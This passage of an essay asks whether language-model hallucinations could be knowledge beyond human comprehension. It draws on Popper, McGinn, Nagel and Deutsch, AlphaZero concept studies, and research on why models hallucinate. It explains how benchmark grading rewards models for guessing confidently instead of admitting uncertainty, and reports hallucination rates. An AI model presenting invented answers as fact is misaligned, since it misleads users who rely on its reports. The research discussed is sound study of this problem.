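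Popper's objective knowledge includes false theories as well as true ones, along with open problems and arguments. Correct machine output that no person has ever understood could count as knowledge in this sense, which seems to be what defenders need. But an invented court case could count too, so calling a hallucination objective knowledge doesn't show whether it is true.

People would trust Popper's tables because the computer worked out the figures by a method that gives correct logarithms. The Library of Babel contains the same tables, with the numbers spelled out in words, but it also contains every misprinted version of them. Even if the two sets of books matched letter for letter, only the computer's printout would give a reader reason to use the figures.

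### Hallucinations as conjectures

Defenders can draw a stronger position from Popper's work if they call a hallucination a conjecture instead of claiming it is already knowledge. In Popper's account, the growth of knowledge starts with a problem. Somebody proposes a tentative theory, which may be entirely mistaken, then criticism and experiments eliminate errors, and new problems emerge. Scientists often don't claim to know that their conjectures are true, or even to believe them.

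Popper also thought that studying theories and the arguments about them was far more important than studying how people came up with them. By that standard, an idea is no worse because a model guessed it, just as Einstein's equations would have deserved the same tests if he had found them in a dream.

John Stuart Mill's defence of free speech in *On Liberty* (1859) supports a similar conclusion. Mill argued that people who silence an opinion lose the chance to exchange error for truth if the opinion is right, and the clearer understanding that comes from seeing truth collide with error if it is wrong. He added that an opinion is often partly true and supplies something the accepted view lacks. If developers removed every output that conflicts with accepted views, they would presumably remove some correct ones.

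Mill's argument fits hallucinations less well than it fits human dissent. He thought that people should hear an unpopular opinion from those who believe it and will defend it in earnest. A model can produce a hallucination that nobody believes, and it can often defend the opposite claim just as fluently. A dissenter also usually has one opinion to defend, while a model can produce thousands of claims in an hour, each of which takes somebody time to refute.

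Neither philosopher gives a reason for presenting guesses as facts. Popper wrote that scientists try to let their false theories "die in their stead", whereas a believer perishes with a false belief. A theory can die in someone's place only if people test it before acting on it. The supermarket app that suggested a recipe for chlorine gas did not warn customers that the recipe was a conjecture. If the app had labelled it as an untested idea, a chemist could have rejected it safely. The Popperian defence is therefore a good argument for letting models speculate openly, but a poor one for letting them present inventions as fact.

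When a conjecture passes a good test, people gain a reason to believe it, as the traditional definition of knowledge requires. Their belief also now comes from a process that tends to weed out falsehoods, as reliabilism requires. A lucky guess meets neither requirement. Popper was stricter and held that a theory that passes its tests has only survived so far.

The original guess deserves more credit in some cases than in others. Anyone who checks a guessed birthday against Kalai's birth certificate will read the date there, so the guess has contributed nothing. A guess is more useful when checking an answer is easier than finding one. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051. If a model suggests 83 and 97, they can confirm the answer in under a minute, whether the model calculated the numbers or made them up.

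### The village in the Monet

In *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, the philosopher Landes (2025) describes how someone can learn from a speaker who doesn't care about the truth. He imagines visiting an art museum with a friend. Bored by Monet's paintings of haystacks but anxious to sound clever, he remarks that the village in the background depicts both stasis and change. The friend studies the painting and decides that this is right, because Monet has kept the village out of focus, so that it is always there and yet subject to the passing of time. Landes then feels guilty and admits that he was bullshitting.

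The friend can reasonably answer "so what?", because the belief no longer rests on Landes's word. If the friend had believed the remark and walked on, the confession would have removed the only reason to believe it.

Landes contrasts this with a man who wants people to think he is an insomniac and always claims to have slept less than he did. If he says he slept three hours, a friend who knows about the habit can infer that he slept longer. Because a lie is connected to the truth, a listener can sometimes work back from one to the other. If the man has no idea how long he slept and says "three hours" because it sounds low, nobody can infer anything from it. The friend can't go and look either, because there is no equivalent of the painting. An isolated hallucination about the man's sleep would be just as uninformative.

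The Monet example is more convincing as a description of how a belief can change its basis than as a test. Someone who looks for stasis and change in a blurred village will probably find them. If Landes had said that the village showed only loneliness, the friend might have found that too. A good test must be one the claim could fail. Landes's other main example, computer code, is a better test because a model's program may crash or give the wrong result however much its user hopes it will work.

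Landes uses the term "epistemic reach" for the things that people could find out for themselves, given enough motivation and effort. He includes even discoveries in physics that he could make only after many years of training. A claim that baffles its first reader may therefore still be within reach of a specialist, or of the same reader ten years later. Even very strange output can be worth having if people follow Landes's advice to use models only for things they can check.

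Checking a claim doesn't always require understanding it, as handwashing at Semmelweis's clinic showed. If a model recommended a treatment for reasons no one could follow, a trial could still show whether it helped patients recover. If it did, people would know that the treatment worked without knowing why.

A model's conjecture can become knowledge unless it has no consequence that anyone can check by reading the output, acting on it or running a program. An output that can't be checked might still be true, but its readers would be like Borges's librarian, holding an accurate book with no way to tell it from the 31 million that differ by one character.

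## Whether there are truths humans cannot understand

According to the unrecognised-knowledge claim, some model output is correct but beyond human comprehension. People use "beyond comprehension" to describe at least four conditions, and in three of them a reader can still understand what a statement means.

People may later come to understand a truth that nobody can explain yet. In 1900 no physicist could explain how the sun had shone for so long, because nobody knew about nuclear fusion. Pupils now learn about it at school.

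An explanation may exist but be too long for one person to read. In 2016 the computer scientists Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that if every whole number from 1 to 7,825 is coloured red or blue, three numbers of the same colour will fit the equation a² + b² = c², as 3, 4 and 5 do. The result is easy to state and each step of the proof is simple, but the computer-generated proof filled 200 terabytes, which would take about 250,000 years to read at an ordinary speed.

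Some truths have no short explanation. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a number, omega, as the probability that a randomly chosen computer program will eventually stop. He proved that a formal theory can determine at most as many of omega's binary digits as there are bits in the theory's axioms, plus a constant. Proving a very long run of digits therefore takes axioms about as long as the run. Even a more intelligent mathematician couldn't find a short explanation for those digits, because none exists.

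Finally, a truth may require concepts that human minds cannot form. Philosophers call this cognitive closure, and no teacher, however good, could overcome it.

### McGinn on the limits of concepts

The term "cognitive closure" comes from the philosopher Colin McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He defines a type of mind as cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property or theory. Monkeys presumably can't form the concept of an electron, but electrons are still real. McGinn distinguishes relative closure, which affects some kinds of mind and not others, from absolute closure, which would affect every possible mind. Only relative closure could support the unrecognised-knowledge claim, since a truth that no mind could grasp would be beyond the model too.

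McGinn argues that humans cannot grasp P, his name for whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. Introspection doesn't reveal P, because it shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain. Looking at the brain doesn't reveal P either, because the senses show us things laid out in space, and McGinn thinks no arrangement in space could let us understand how grey matter has experiences.

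Scientists can often infer what they can't perceive. For example, they arrived at the concept of a molecule by imagining objects like those they could see, but much smaller. McGinn replies that inference won't lead to P, because observations of the brain are physical data, which call only for physical explanations. He adds that larger brains wouldn't help our descendants if they still formed concepts from perception and introspection. In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, a review of McGinn in the London Review of Books, Jerry Fodor writes that either people aren't smart enough for the problem or they are "smart in the wrong way", and McGinn argues for the second.

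The step about inference looks weak. Consciousness researchers use more than physical data. They also ask people what they are experiencing while a scanner records their brains, and explaining the match between the reports and the recordings does require something like P. McGinn agrees that some theory must account for these correlations. People may never find that theory, but the nature of the data doesn't rule out finding it. In *Against McGinn's Mysterianism*, Demircioğlu raises a related objection. He accepts that a natural solution could exist and still be out of human reach, but argues that McGinn's particular reasons for thinking it out of reach conflict with his claim that it exists.

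### Having a true theory without grasping it

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, object that McGinn confuses representational understanding, which is having an accurate theory of something, with psychological understanding, which is finding a theory intuitive. Either can occur without the other. Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy was intuitive to people for centuries but false. Quantum mechanics allows a particle to be in two places at once, which may never be intuitive to anyone, but physicists use its equations to describe particles accurately.

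Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn's evidence is mostly bafflement, which shows at best that a true theory of consciousness wouldn't feel satisfying. It doesn't show that nobody could write such a theory down and test it. They claim that McGinn hasn't found an area closed to the human mind, but not to have proved that there are none.

The linguist Noam Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, gives an example from physics that fits their distinction. Galileo and his successors thought they understood a phenomenon only if a craftsman could in principle build a machine that reproduced it, with parts pushing on one another. Newton's gravity acts across empty space without contact. Newton called the idea an absurdity, and the philosopher John Locke found it inconceivable. Later physicists settled for theories they could understand, even if the world those theories described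 remained inconceivable. Chomsky regards this as a lowering of science's goals. But anyone who uses Newton's equations to predict an eclipse has a theory that represents the world well, however strange gravity seems. If machine output were beyond comprehension only in the way gravity was for Newton, people could still state it, use it and check it.

### Chomsky's truism

Chomsky thinks it is a "truism" for anyone who accepts modern biology that human understanding has limits. The genes that let people grow arms and legs also prevent them from growing wings, and he sees no reason to expect the mind to be different. Rats, for example, can't learn a maze based on prime numbers, where the right turns might come at the second, third, fifth and seventh forks, no matter how much training they receive, because they lack the concept. A problem that is a mystery to one species may be easy for another,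 and ants may solve by instinct some that people cannot understand.

Any definite structure excludes something, but it needn't exclude any truths. The 26 letters of the English alphabet can't form a Chinese character, yet an English writer can describe one stroke by stroke. Chomsky himself mentions that people can't navigate as ants do but can sometimes match them by using instruments. His argument makes closure unsurprising but doesn't show that humans have it. Humans may differ from rats in a way that matters here, such as having language and mathematics.

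In an informal essay, *A Future Artificial Intelligence May Attain Concepts Unknown To Mankind*, the computer scientist David Luckham argues that all human concepts derive from experience of life on earth. He contends that an AI system with access to telescopes, particle detectors and space probes could develop concepts it could never explain to us. But human scientists also receive readings from those instruments, and Luckham's own list of human concepts includes quantum entanglement, which nobody encounters in daily life.

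### Nagel's bat

Thomas Nagel's *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974) gives the most convincing example of a truth humans cannot understand. Most bats find their way by shrieking and detecting the echoes. A biologist could learn everything about a bat's ears and nerves without learning what the echoes are like for the bat. Imagining oneself with webbed arms, hanging upside down in an attic, shows only what it would be like for a person to behave like a bat. Nagel concludes that there are "facts beyond the reach of human concepts".

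Nagel answers doubts that such facts exist by reversing the roles. Intelligent Martians might be unable to form any idea of human experience, but they would be wrong to conclude that there was nothing in particular that it was like to be human. We know this because we have the experience. Nagel also separates facts that people happen never to discover from facts they couldn't discover even if the species lasted for ever. Facts about transfinite numbers would have been in the first group if the Black Death had killed everyone before Georg Cantor discovered them, because the human mind was capable of grasping them.

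The argument assumes that what it is like to be a bat is a fact. The philosophers David Lewis and Lawrence Nemirow have argued that knowing what an experience is like is a set of abilities, such as being able to imagine and recognise it. On their view, people who can't imagine perceiving by sonar lack a skill, like someone who can't ride a bicycle, but they aren't missing a truth. Philosophers still dispute this view.

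Even if Nagel is right, his argument covers little of what language models write about. He says a Martian who couldn't see could still understand lightning, because lightning has an objective character that doesn't depend on how it looks. The same is presumably true of proteins and planets. Nagel also describes the facts closed to humans as ones that no proposition in a human language expresses. If so, a chatbot's English sentence can't express such a fact, and a reader who dismisses the sentence hasn't missed one. To express one, the output would have to use some other notation, or English words in a new sense. Nagel later described his position as fairly close to McGinn's "but without his pessimism".

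### Davidson on untranslatable languages

The philosopher Donald Davidson, in his essay *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), argued against the idea of a wholly alien set of concepts. He assumed that a creature with such concepts would have a language we couldn't translate at all, and asked what evidence could show that it was a language. To interpret strangers, a listener has to work out what they believe and what their words mean at the same time, which is possible only by assuming that most of their beliefs are ones the listener considers true. If someone points at rain and makes the same sound each time, the listener guesses that the sound means "rain", which assumes that the speaker has noticed the rain. Davidson thought that if no such interpretation works for anything the strangers do, the listener has no reason to call their noises speech.

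Davidson's premise that translation is the only evidence of language can be tested against Linear A, a script found on clay tablets in Crete. Nobody can read most of it, but scholars accept it as writing because the signs recur in orderly groups, often next to numerals. Davidson could answer that somebody may yet translate Linear A, and that the numerals are already a partial translation. His argument is about total failure of translation, so it allows for a few alien ideas against a background of shared ones.

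In *The View from Nowhere*, Nagel accused Davidson of a form of idealism, the doctrine that reality depends on minds. *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* states the doctrine roughly as the claim that, necessarily, if something exists, somebody who counts as one of us could conceive that it exists. Nagel argued against it by imagining people whose mental age never rises above nine. A philosopher among them could reason just as Davidson did and conclude that nothing lies beyond what nine-year-olds can conceive. That philosopher would be mistaken, because other people can grasp truths of advanced mathematics that nine-year-olds cannot.

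Nagel seems to be right that a truth can exist even if we could not recognise a statement of it. But Davidson's question about evidence is still worth asking of anyone who says that a particular page of gibberish is a message from a superior mind. A language model also learns from human text and writes mostly in human words, so its output is unlikely to be completely untranslatable, which is the case Davidson's argument rules out.

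### Deutsch and universal explainers

Arguments that human understanding has limits usually compare people with animals. The review of Nagel's book in *The New York Review of Books* suggests that people may be unable to grasp a more advanced physics, just as a dog can't understand calculus. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch rejects the analogy. He argues that people crossed a threshold that dogs did not and became "universal explainers", able in principle to explain anything that has an explanation.

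Deutsch's argument relies on a result in the theory of computing. Given enough memory and time, a universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, so an old laptop could eventually finish any calculation that a supercomputer can. Deutsch holds that minds are programs running on brains, so a superior mind could outdo ours only by being faster or having more memory, and people can make up for both with paper and machines. He thinks that claiming something would still be beyond us means claiming that it has no explanation, which amounts to believing in magic.

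Chomsky opposes the view that the human mind has no limits, and cites Deutsch's view that progress is potentially "unbounded" as an example. He thinks people who reject such limits exempt the mind from principles they accept for the rest of the body. Deutsch can answer that a universal computer is a physical object with a fixed structure, but that structure doesn't limit which programs it can run.

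The more doubtful premise is that anyone who can carry out a mind's steps thereby understands what it understands. The philosopher John Searle challenged this premise in 1980 with the example of a man who follows written rules for answering questions in Chinese without knowing any Chinese. Likewise, someone with enough paper could work through every multiplication in a chess program and arrive at its next move without learning why the move was good. Deutsch could reply that the understanding is itself a program, which a brain with enough added memory could run. But nobody has shown that a brain can acquire every program through study. If the brain needed surgery or extra circuits, McGinn could say that a different type of mind had done the understanding, and the disagreement would then be partly about who counts as human.

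### Fitch's proof

There is a short proof that some truths are unknowable, and it looks at first like support for closure. The American logician Frederic Fitch published it in 1963, crediting an anonymous referee whom historians later identified as Alonzo Church. Write Kp for "somebody, at some time, knows that p". The proof assumes that whoever knows "p and q" knows each part, and that nobody can know something false. It then runs:

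1. Suppose that p is true and nobody ever knows it. Then the statement "p, and nobody ever knows that p", or p ∧ ¬Kp, is true.
2. Suppose that somebody knows this statement: K(p ∧ ¬Kp).
3. That person knows each part, so Kp and K¬Kp.
4. Only truths can be known, so K¬Kp gives ¬Kp, which contradicts Kp.
5. Therefore nobody can know p ∧ ¬Kp, even though it is true.

If there is any unknown truth, there is also an unknowable one. Suppose an oak in Vienna had an even number of leaves at noon on 1 May 1850 and nobody ever counted them. Then the statement "the number was even and nobody ever knows it was" is true but unknowable. Somebody could have counted the leaves and learned that the first half was true, but the second half would then have been false.

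Anyone can understand the sentence about the oak, but nobody can know it, however clever they are, because knowing one half would make the other half false. The proof doesn't support the unrecognised-knowledge claim, because "somebody" includes machines, so a superintelligent machine couldn't know the statement either.

If K covers only human knowledge, a machine could know a truth that no human could know. For example, a machine that had secretly counted the leaves could know that the number was even and that no human ever knows it. That truth could still be stated in plain English, though, and if the machine told people the count and they came to know it, the statement would be false.

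### Endgame tables

Games are a good test of these distinctions because the rules determine who has won, even if no one understands how. In a discussion on LessWrong, the researcher David Manheim asked whether there are achievements that human minds could never follow. He suggested that chess might be a counterexample, because even superhuman programs mostly play moves that people can make sense of afterwards. The writer Gwern replied that some areas of chess are "just plain inscrutable", and gave endgame tables as an example.

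An endgame table lists the best move in every chess position with few pieces. Programmers build one by working backwards from every checkmate, finding the positions from which a player can force checkmate in one move, then in two, and so on until every position has a result. The tables for seven pieces cover hundreds of trillions of positions, and some of the forced wins take more than 500 moves. Gwern argued that any human feeling of understanding a 50-move forced win from a table is largely illusory. The moves are right because of the whole tree of possible continuations, and no compact idea, such as attacking two pieces at once with a knight, explains them.

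Manheim answered that the endgame tables come from exhaustive search, not greater intelligence. A program that looks up its endgame moves has no deeper insight than a person who looks them up. He added that exhaustive search won't work in fields such as designing viruses, which have far too many possibilities. A machine could outdo people there only through something more like judgement, as in AlphaGo's move 37, which surprised Go experts.

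An endgame table is certainly too long for one reader, and Gwern may also be right that many of its entries have no short explanation that a player could use. Nobody has proved this, though, and another participant suggested that there might be an elegant way of looking at these endings that no one has found. The rules of chess and the method of working backwards fit on a page and determine every entry, so in one respect a short explanation does exist, but applying it takes an enormous amount of calculation. The tables still aren't an example of closure, because anyone who knows the rules understands what "White wins in 50 moves" means and could check any single line of play.

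### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Manheim's reply leaves open whether a program with good judgement uses concepts that people can't form. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) nevertheless reports that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from the network they studied. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people didn't already have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

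Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a direction v in the space of AlphaZero's internal activations, the numbers its network computes for a position. AlphaZero explores many possible continuations before choosing a move. From these, they took the continuation it preferred, with activations z⁺, and a worse one, with activations z⁻. They then searched for the simplest v, the one whose entries have the smallest total size, that satisfied v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at each step. This condition means that the concept is at least as strong in the preferred continuation as in the worse one.

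Most of these directions were of no use, so the researchers filtered them. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept and checked whether it then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. Requiring that this version had not already learned the concept removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. To select for novelty, they then kept only concepts that they could reconstruct more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from grandmasters' games, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder and left fewer than 2 per cent of the original candidates.

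The four grandmasters all held or had held world championship titles. Each first tried to solve four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, without any explanation in words, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
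|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The published paper gives the last score as 7 out of 15, but its reported gain of 6 percentage points fits a total of 16, as do the figures of 38 and 44 per cent in the 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. The players' combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24.

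In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, to attack a knight and provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly wasteful detour drew the pawn forward and weakened the position of Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better game. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost. Players know each of these ideas separately, but combining them was new. The grandmasters described some of AlphaZero's moves as "something new" and "not natural".

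The evidence that the players learned the concepts is encouraging but thin. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, a measure of how far chance could have shifted that average, but the spread of results across concepts implies that it is at least 0.3. The gain is still more than twice that. No comparison group studied ordinary puzzles, and the researchers, who call the study a proof of concept, acknowledge that the teaching may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves.

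If the grandmasters did learn, some ideas that are absent from human games are within human reach. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines another chess network that plays at grandmaster level. The network's early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50 to 65 per cent in deeper layers. The paper describes the deeper representations as "alien". Alien here means unlike the concepts people already have, and the grandmasters' results suggest that people can sometimes learn such concepts from examples.

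The AlphaZero study couldn't have identified a concept that humans cannot understand. Such a concept might have passed the teaching test, because the student was another version of AlphaZero. The grandmasters didn't improve on five concepts, but their scores can't distinguish a concept humans cannot understand from an ordinary one that takes more than four examples to learn.

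## Why models hallucinate and what their internal states show

When a model's answer looks wrong to readers, the model may know more than they do, or it may not know the answer and have made one up. The unrecognised-knowledge claim requires the first to happen at least sometimes. To investigate, researchers can work out mathematically which errors training should produce, ask a model the same question a thousand times, and examine the numbers its network computes before it answers.

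### Judging statements and generating them

Kalai and colleagues start with the task of judging whether a statement is valid, which seems easier than writing. A model that never generated invalid statements would have to be able to tell them from valid ones, at least implicitly. If a model can't do this, some of its output will be wrong, and their main theorem gives a minimum error rate.

Take a finite set of plausible statements and divide it into the valid ones, V, and the errors, E. In the judging test, half the statements come from the kind of text the model trained on, which Kalai and colleagues assume contains no errors. The other half are random errors, all equally likely. A language model assigns a probability to every statement, so it can serve as the judge. It accepts a statement as valid if the probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. The theorem is then:

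error rate of output ≥ 2 × error rate in the judging test − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between the accepted statements' share of the model's output and their share of real text.

Suppose a large body of text gives the birthdays of 1,000 people, all equally often, but the sample used for training includes only 800 of them. With 365 dates for each person, there are 365,000 possible statements, of which 1,000 are valid and 364,000 are errors. The model has learned the 800 birthdays perfectly and spreads its guesses about the other 200 people evenly over the year.

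1. The threshold is 1/364,000.
2. The model gives each of the 800 birthdays it learned a probability of 1/1,000, far above the threshold, so it correctly accepts them.
3. For each of the other 200 people, it spreads the same 1/1,000 over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365,000, just below the threshold, so the model rejects them all, including the 200 true birthdays.
4. Those 200 are a fifth of the valid statements, and valid statements are half the test, so the model misjudges 10 per cent of the test.
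5. Doubling that gives 20 per cent. The term |V|/|E| is 1,000/364,000, or about 0.3 per cent. The term δ is zero, because the accepted statements make up 80 per cent of both the model's output and the larger body of text. At least 19.7 per cent of the output must therefore be wrong.

The true figure in this example is 19.9 per cent, because the model guesses for a fifth of the people and 364 out of 365 of those guesses are wrong.

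The model could avoid all these errors by answering "I don't know" about the 200 people, since Kalai and colleagues count that answer as valid. The theorem allows this because "I don't know" would then make up 20 per cent of the model's output but none of the original text, so δ would rise to 20 per cent and the minimum would vanish. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common view that all language models must hallucinate. They argue that the first stage of training, which teaches a model to imitate text, keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities. Models at that stage, called base models, should therefore be expected to make such errors.

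### Facts that appear once

Nobody knows how many birthdays are missing from a model's training data. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a question will concern one of the missing birthdays, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose ten training examples about birthdays include four about Einstein, three about Marie Curie, and one each about three obscure people. If one example is removed at random, there is a 3-in-10 chance that the remaining nine don't mention that person. The chance that the next birthday question concerns someone new is therefore about 30 per cent.

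Facts that appear once thus indicate how many facts the model has never seen, even if it has memorised every fact that it saw once. If 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The exact result subtracts some corrections. With N training examples, a share s of them appearing once, and at least m wrong answers to each question, it holds with 99 per cent probability that:

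error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For birthdays, m is 364. If s is 20 per cent and δ is zero, the minimum error rate is 18 per cent with 100 million examples but less than 8 per cent with a million. This minimum is therefore a weak guarantee for small data sets, although the real error rate may be much higher.

This result assumes that each correct answer is random and unrelated to the others, and that the questions follow the same distribution as the training examples. The first assumption fits birthdays, which follow no pattern, but not protein shapes or planetary orbits, where a model may correctly predict a case it has never seen. The analysis shows that hallucinations can arise without hidden knowledge, but it does not rule out that models have such knowledge.

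*Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of this theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, defines a fact as any statement that the source text could contain. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement was a correct new theorem. Kalai and colleagues now allow errors to be defined as plausible falsehoods, but no proof of this kind can show that a particular surprising statement is false.

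Models also make errors for reasons other than missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK partly because the software splits the word into tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K, which hides the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Models also repeat misconceptions from their training text, and fail at problems that would take too much computation, such as breaking a good cipher. None of these explanations requires the model to understand more than its readers do.

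### Why grading rewards guessing

After the first stage of training, developers train a model further and compare versions on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, while the tenth gave partial credit.

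The model in the birthday example could either guess the 200 birthdays it never learned or admit that it doesn't know them. On average, its results would be:

| | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score with no penalty | Score with one point off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 800.5 | 199.5 | 0 | 800.5 | 601 |
| Admits ignorance | 800 | 0 | 200 | 800 | 800 |

Under the usual grading, the model that guesses scores higher, even though it makes about 200 false statements. The advantage is tiny for birthdays but grows when guesses are more likely to be right. A guess on a four-option multiple-choice question earns a quarter of a point on average.

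Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target, t, in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then earns an average of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points by answering. This is more than zero, the score for "I don't know", only if p is greater than t. The penalty for an error is one point at a target of 0.5 and nine points at 0.9.

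Kalai and colleagues' arithmetic is hard to dispute. Their further claim that hallucinations persist because of benchmarks is plausible, but they support it with reasoning about incentives rather than an experiment. Testing it would require comparing two similar models, one trained with penalties for errors and one without.

### How often current models hallucinate

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has a benchmark that does penalise errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models answer without searching the web and are told to answer only if they are confident. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that aren't fully correct, which include wrong answers, partial answers and refusals.

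In November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 each answered 39 per cent of the questions correctly. GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81 per cent and Grok 4's was 64 per cent, so GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about 49 per cent of all the questions and Grok 4 to about 39 per cent. The two models showed the same amount of knowledge, but GPT-5 guessed more often. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, got 16 per cent right but had a lower hallucination rate, 26 per cent, because it often declined to answer.

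Models have since improved a great deal. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised test that drops questions that had become too easy, Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79 per cent correctly. Its net score, correct answers minus wrong ones, is 67, which implies that about 12 per cent of its answers are wrong. When it fails to give the right answer, it therefore still gives a wrong one more than half the time. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 per cent. The tiny model LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8 per cent, so a model can hallucinate rarely without knowing much.

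The trend isn't uniform, even within one company. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did. It gives more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower. We would expect this if many hallucinations are guesses that a more cautious model would have withheld.

### Do repeated answers agree?

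If a model holds a fact, it should usually give the same answer when asked again, whereas a guess should vary, as the three birthdays did. Answers need to be compared by meaning, because "14 March" and "the fourteenth of March" are the same answer.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) solved this problem in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They sampled several answers to each question and used a language model to group those with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. In the simplest version of the method, the semantic entropy is

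H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers with meaning c. Ten answers that all mean 14 March give an entropy of zero. Three different birthdays give log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, the highest possible value for three answers.

Researchers usually score such detectors by AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, against 0.69 for a similar measure that ignored meaning. So disagreement among answers is evidence of error, though far from proof.

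A model can give the same answer consistently and still be wrong, so its persistence isn't evidence that a hallucination is true. A model trained before the Paris Olympics, for example, will name Tokyo as the latest host every time. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) gives examples in which a model gave a false answer with high probability and low semantic entropy even though it had the correct information. *HACK* (2025) finds that such confident errors form a consistent group rather than just noise.

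Disagreement among a model's answers also does not show that every answer is false. A model might solve a difficult puzzle once in fifty attempts and give a different wrong answer each of the other times. The semantic entropy would be high, but the one solution would still be correct.

### Signals for familiar names

A model that has learned facts about a subject should also process its name differently from an unfamiliar one. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this difference in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

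They then examined the network's activations with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks them into simpler components. Some components responded almost only to known names and others almost only to unknown ones, across all four categories. For example, a "known" component responded to LeBron James and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", while an "unknown" component responded to an invented player called Wilson Brown and to "Turquoise Submarine".

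Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these components affect behaviour by changing them while the model answered 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the "unknown" component in the smallest model, it declined to answer almost every question. When they removed its direction from the network's weights, the model declined far less often. Strengthening the "known" component had a smaller effect overall, but it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

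In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, by tracing how its internal components affect one another. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, the model declined unfamiliar questions by default, but circuits that respond to known names overrode that default, sometimes wrongly. The model at first declined a question about Michael Batkin, a person the researchers had made up. When they added signals of familiarity, it began to hallucinate.

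These experiments are strong evidence that the signal causes the behaviour, because the behaviour changed when the researchers changed the signal. The false signal made the model answer, but it supplied no facts about Batkin, since none exist. The content of the answer must have come from elsewhere, presumably from what usually follows a name in a biography.

A similar failure could happen naturally when a model's training data included a name but not the fact in question. Asked about Kalai's dissertation, ChatGPT named the right university, Carnegie Mellon, but gave the wrong title and a date one year too late. It may have learned enough about Kalai to recognise his name without learning the title. Nobody has traced that answer through the network, so this is only a likely explanation.

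The signal reflects how familiar a name is, not whether a statement is true, which limits its use as evidence for the unrecognised-knowledge claim. A model could produce a sound new idea about a protein it had hardly read about, or nonsense about Einstein.

### Probes that detect errors

A more direct approach is to look for signs of error itself. Researchers collect a network's activations for many answers, label the answers as right or wrong, and train a simple program called a probe to predict the labels from the activations. If the probe also works on new answers, the activations contain information about correctness.

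Ferrando and colleagues found a single component in a small Gemma model whose activations before the answer began separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same component responded to phrases such as "remains under investigation" in a report about the cause of a fire, so it seems to represent something being unknown.

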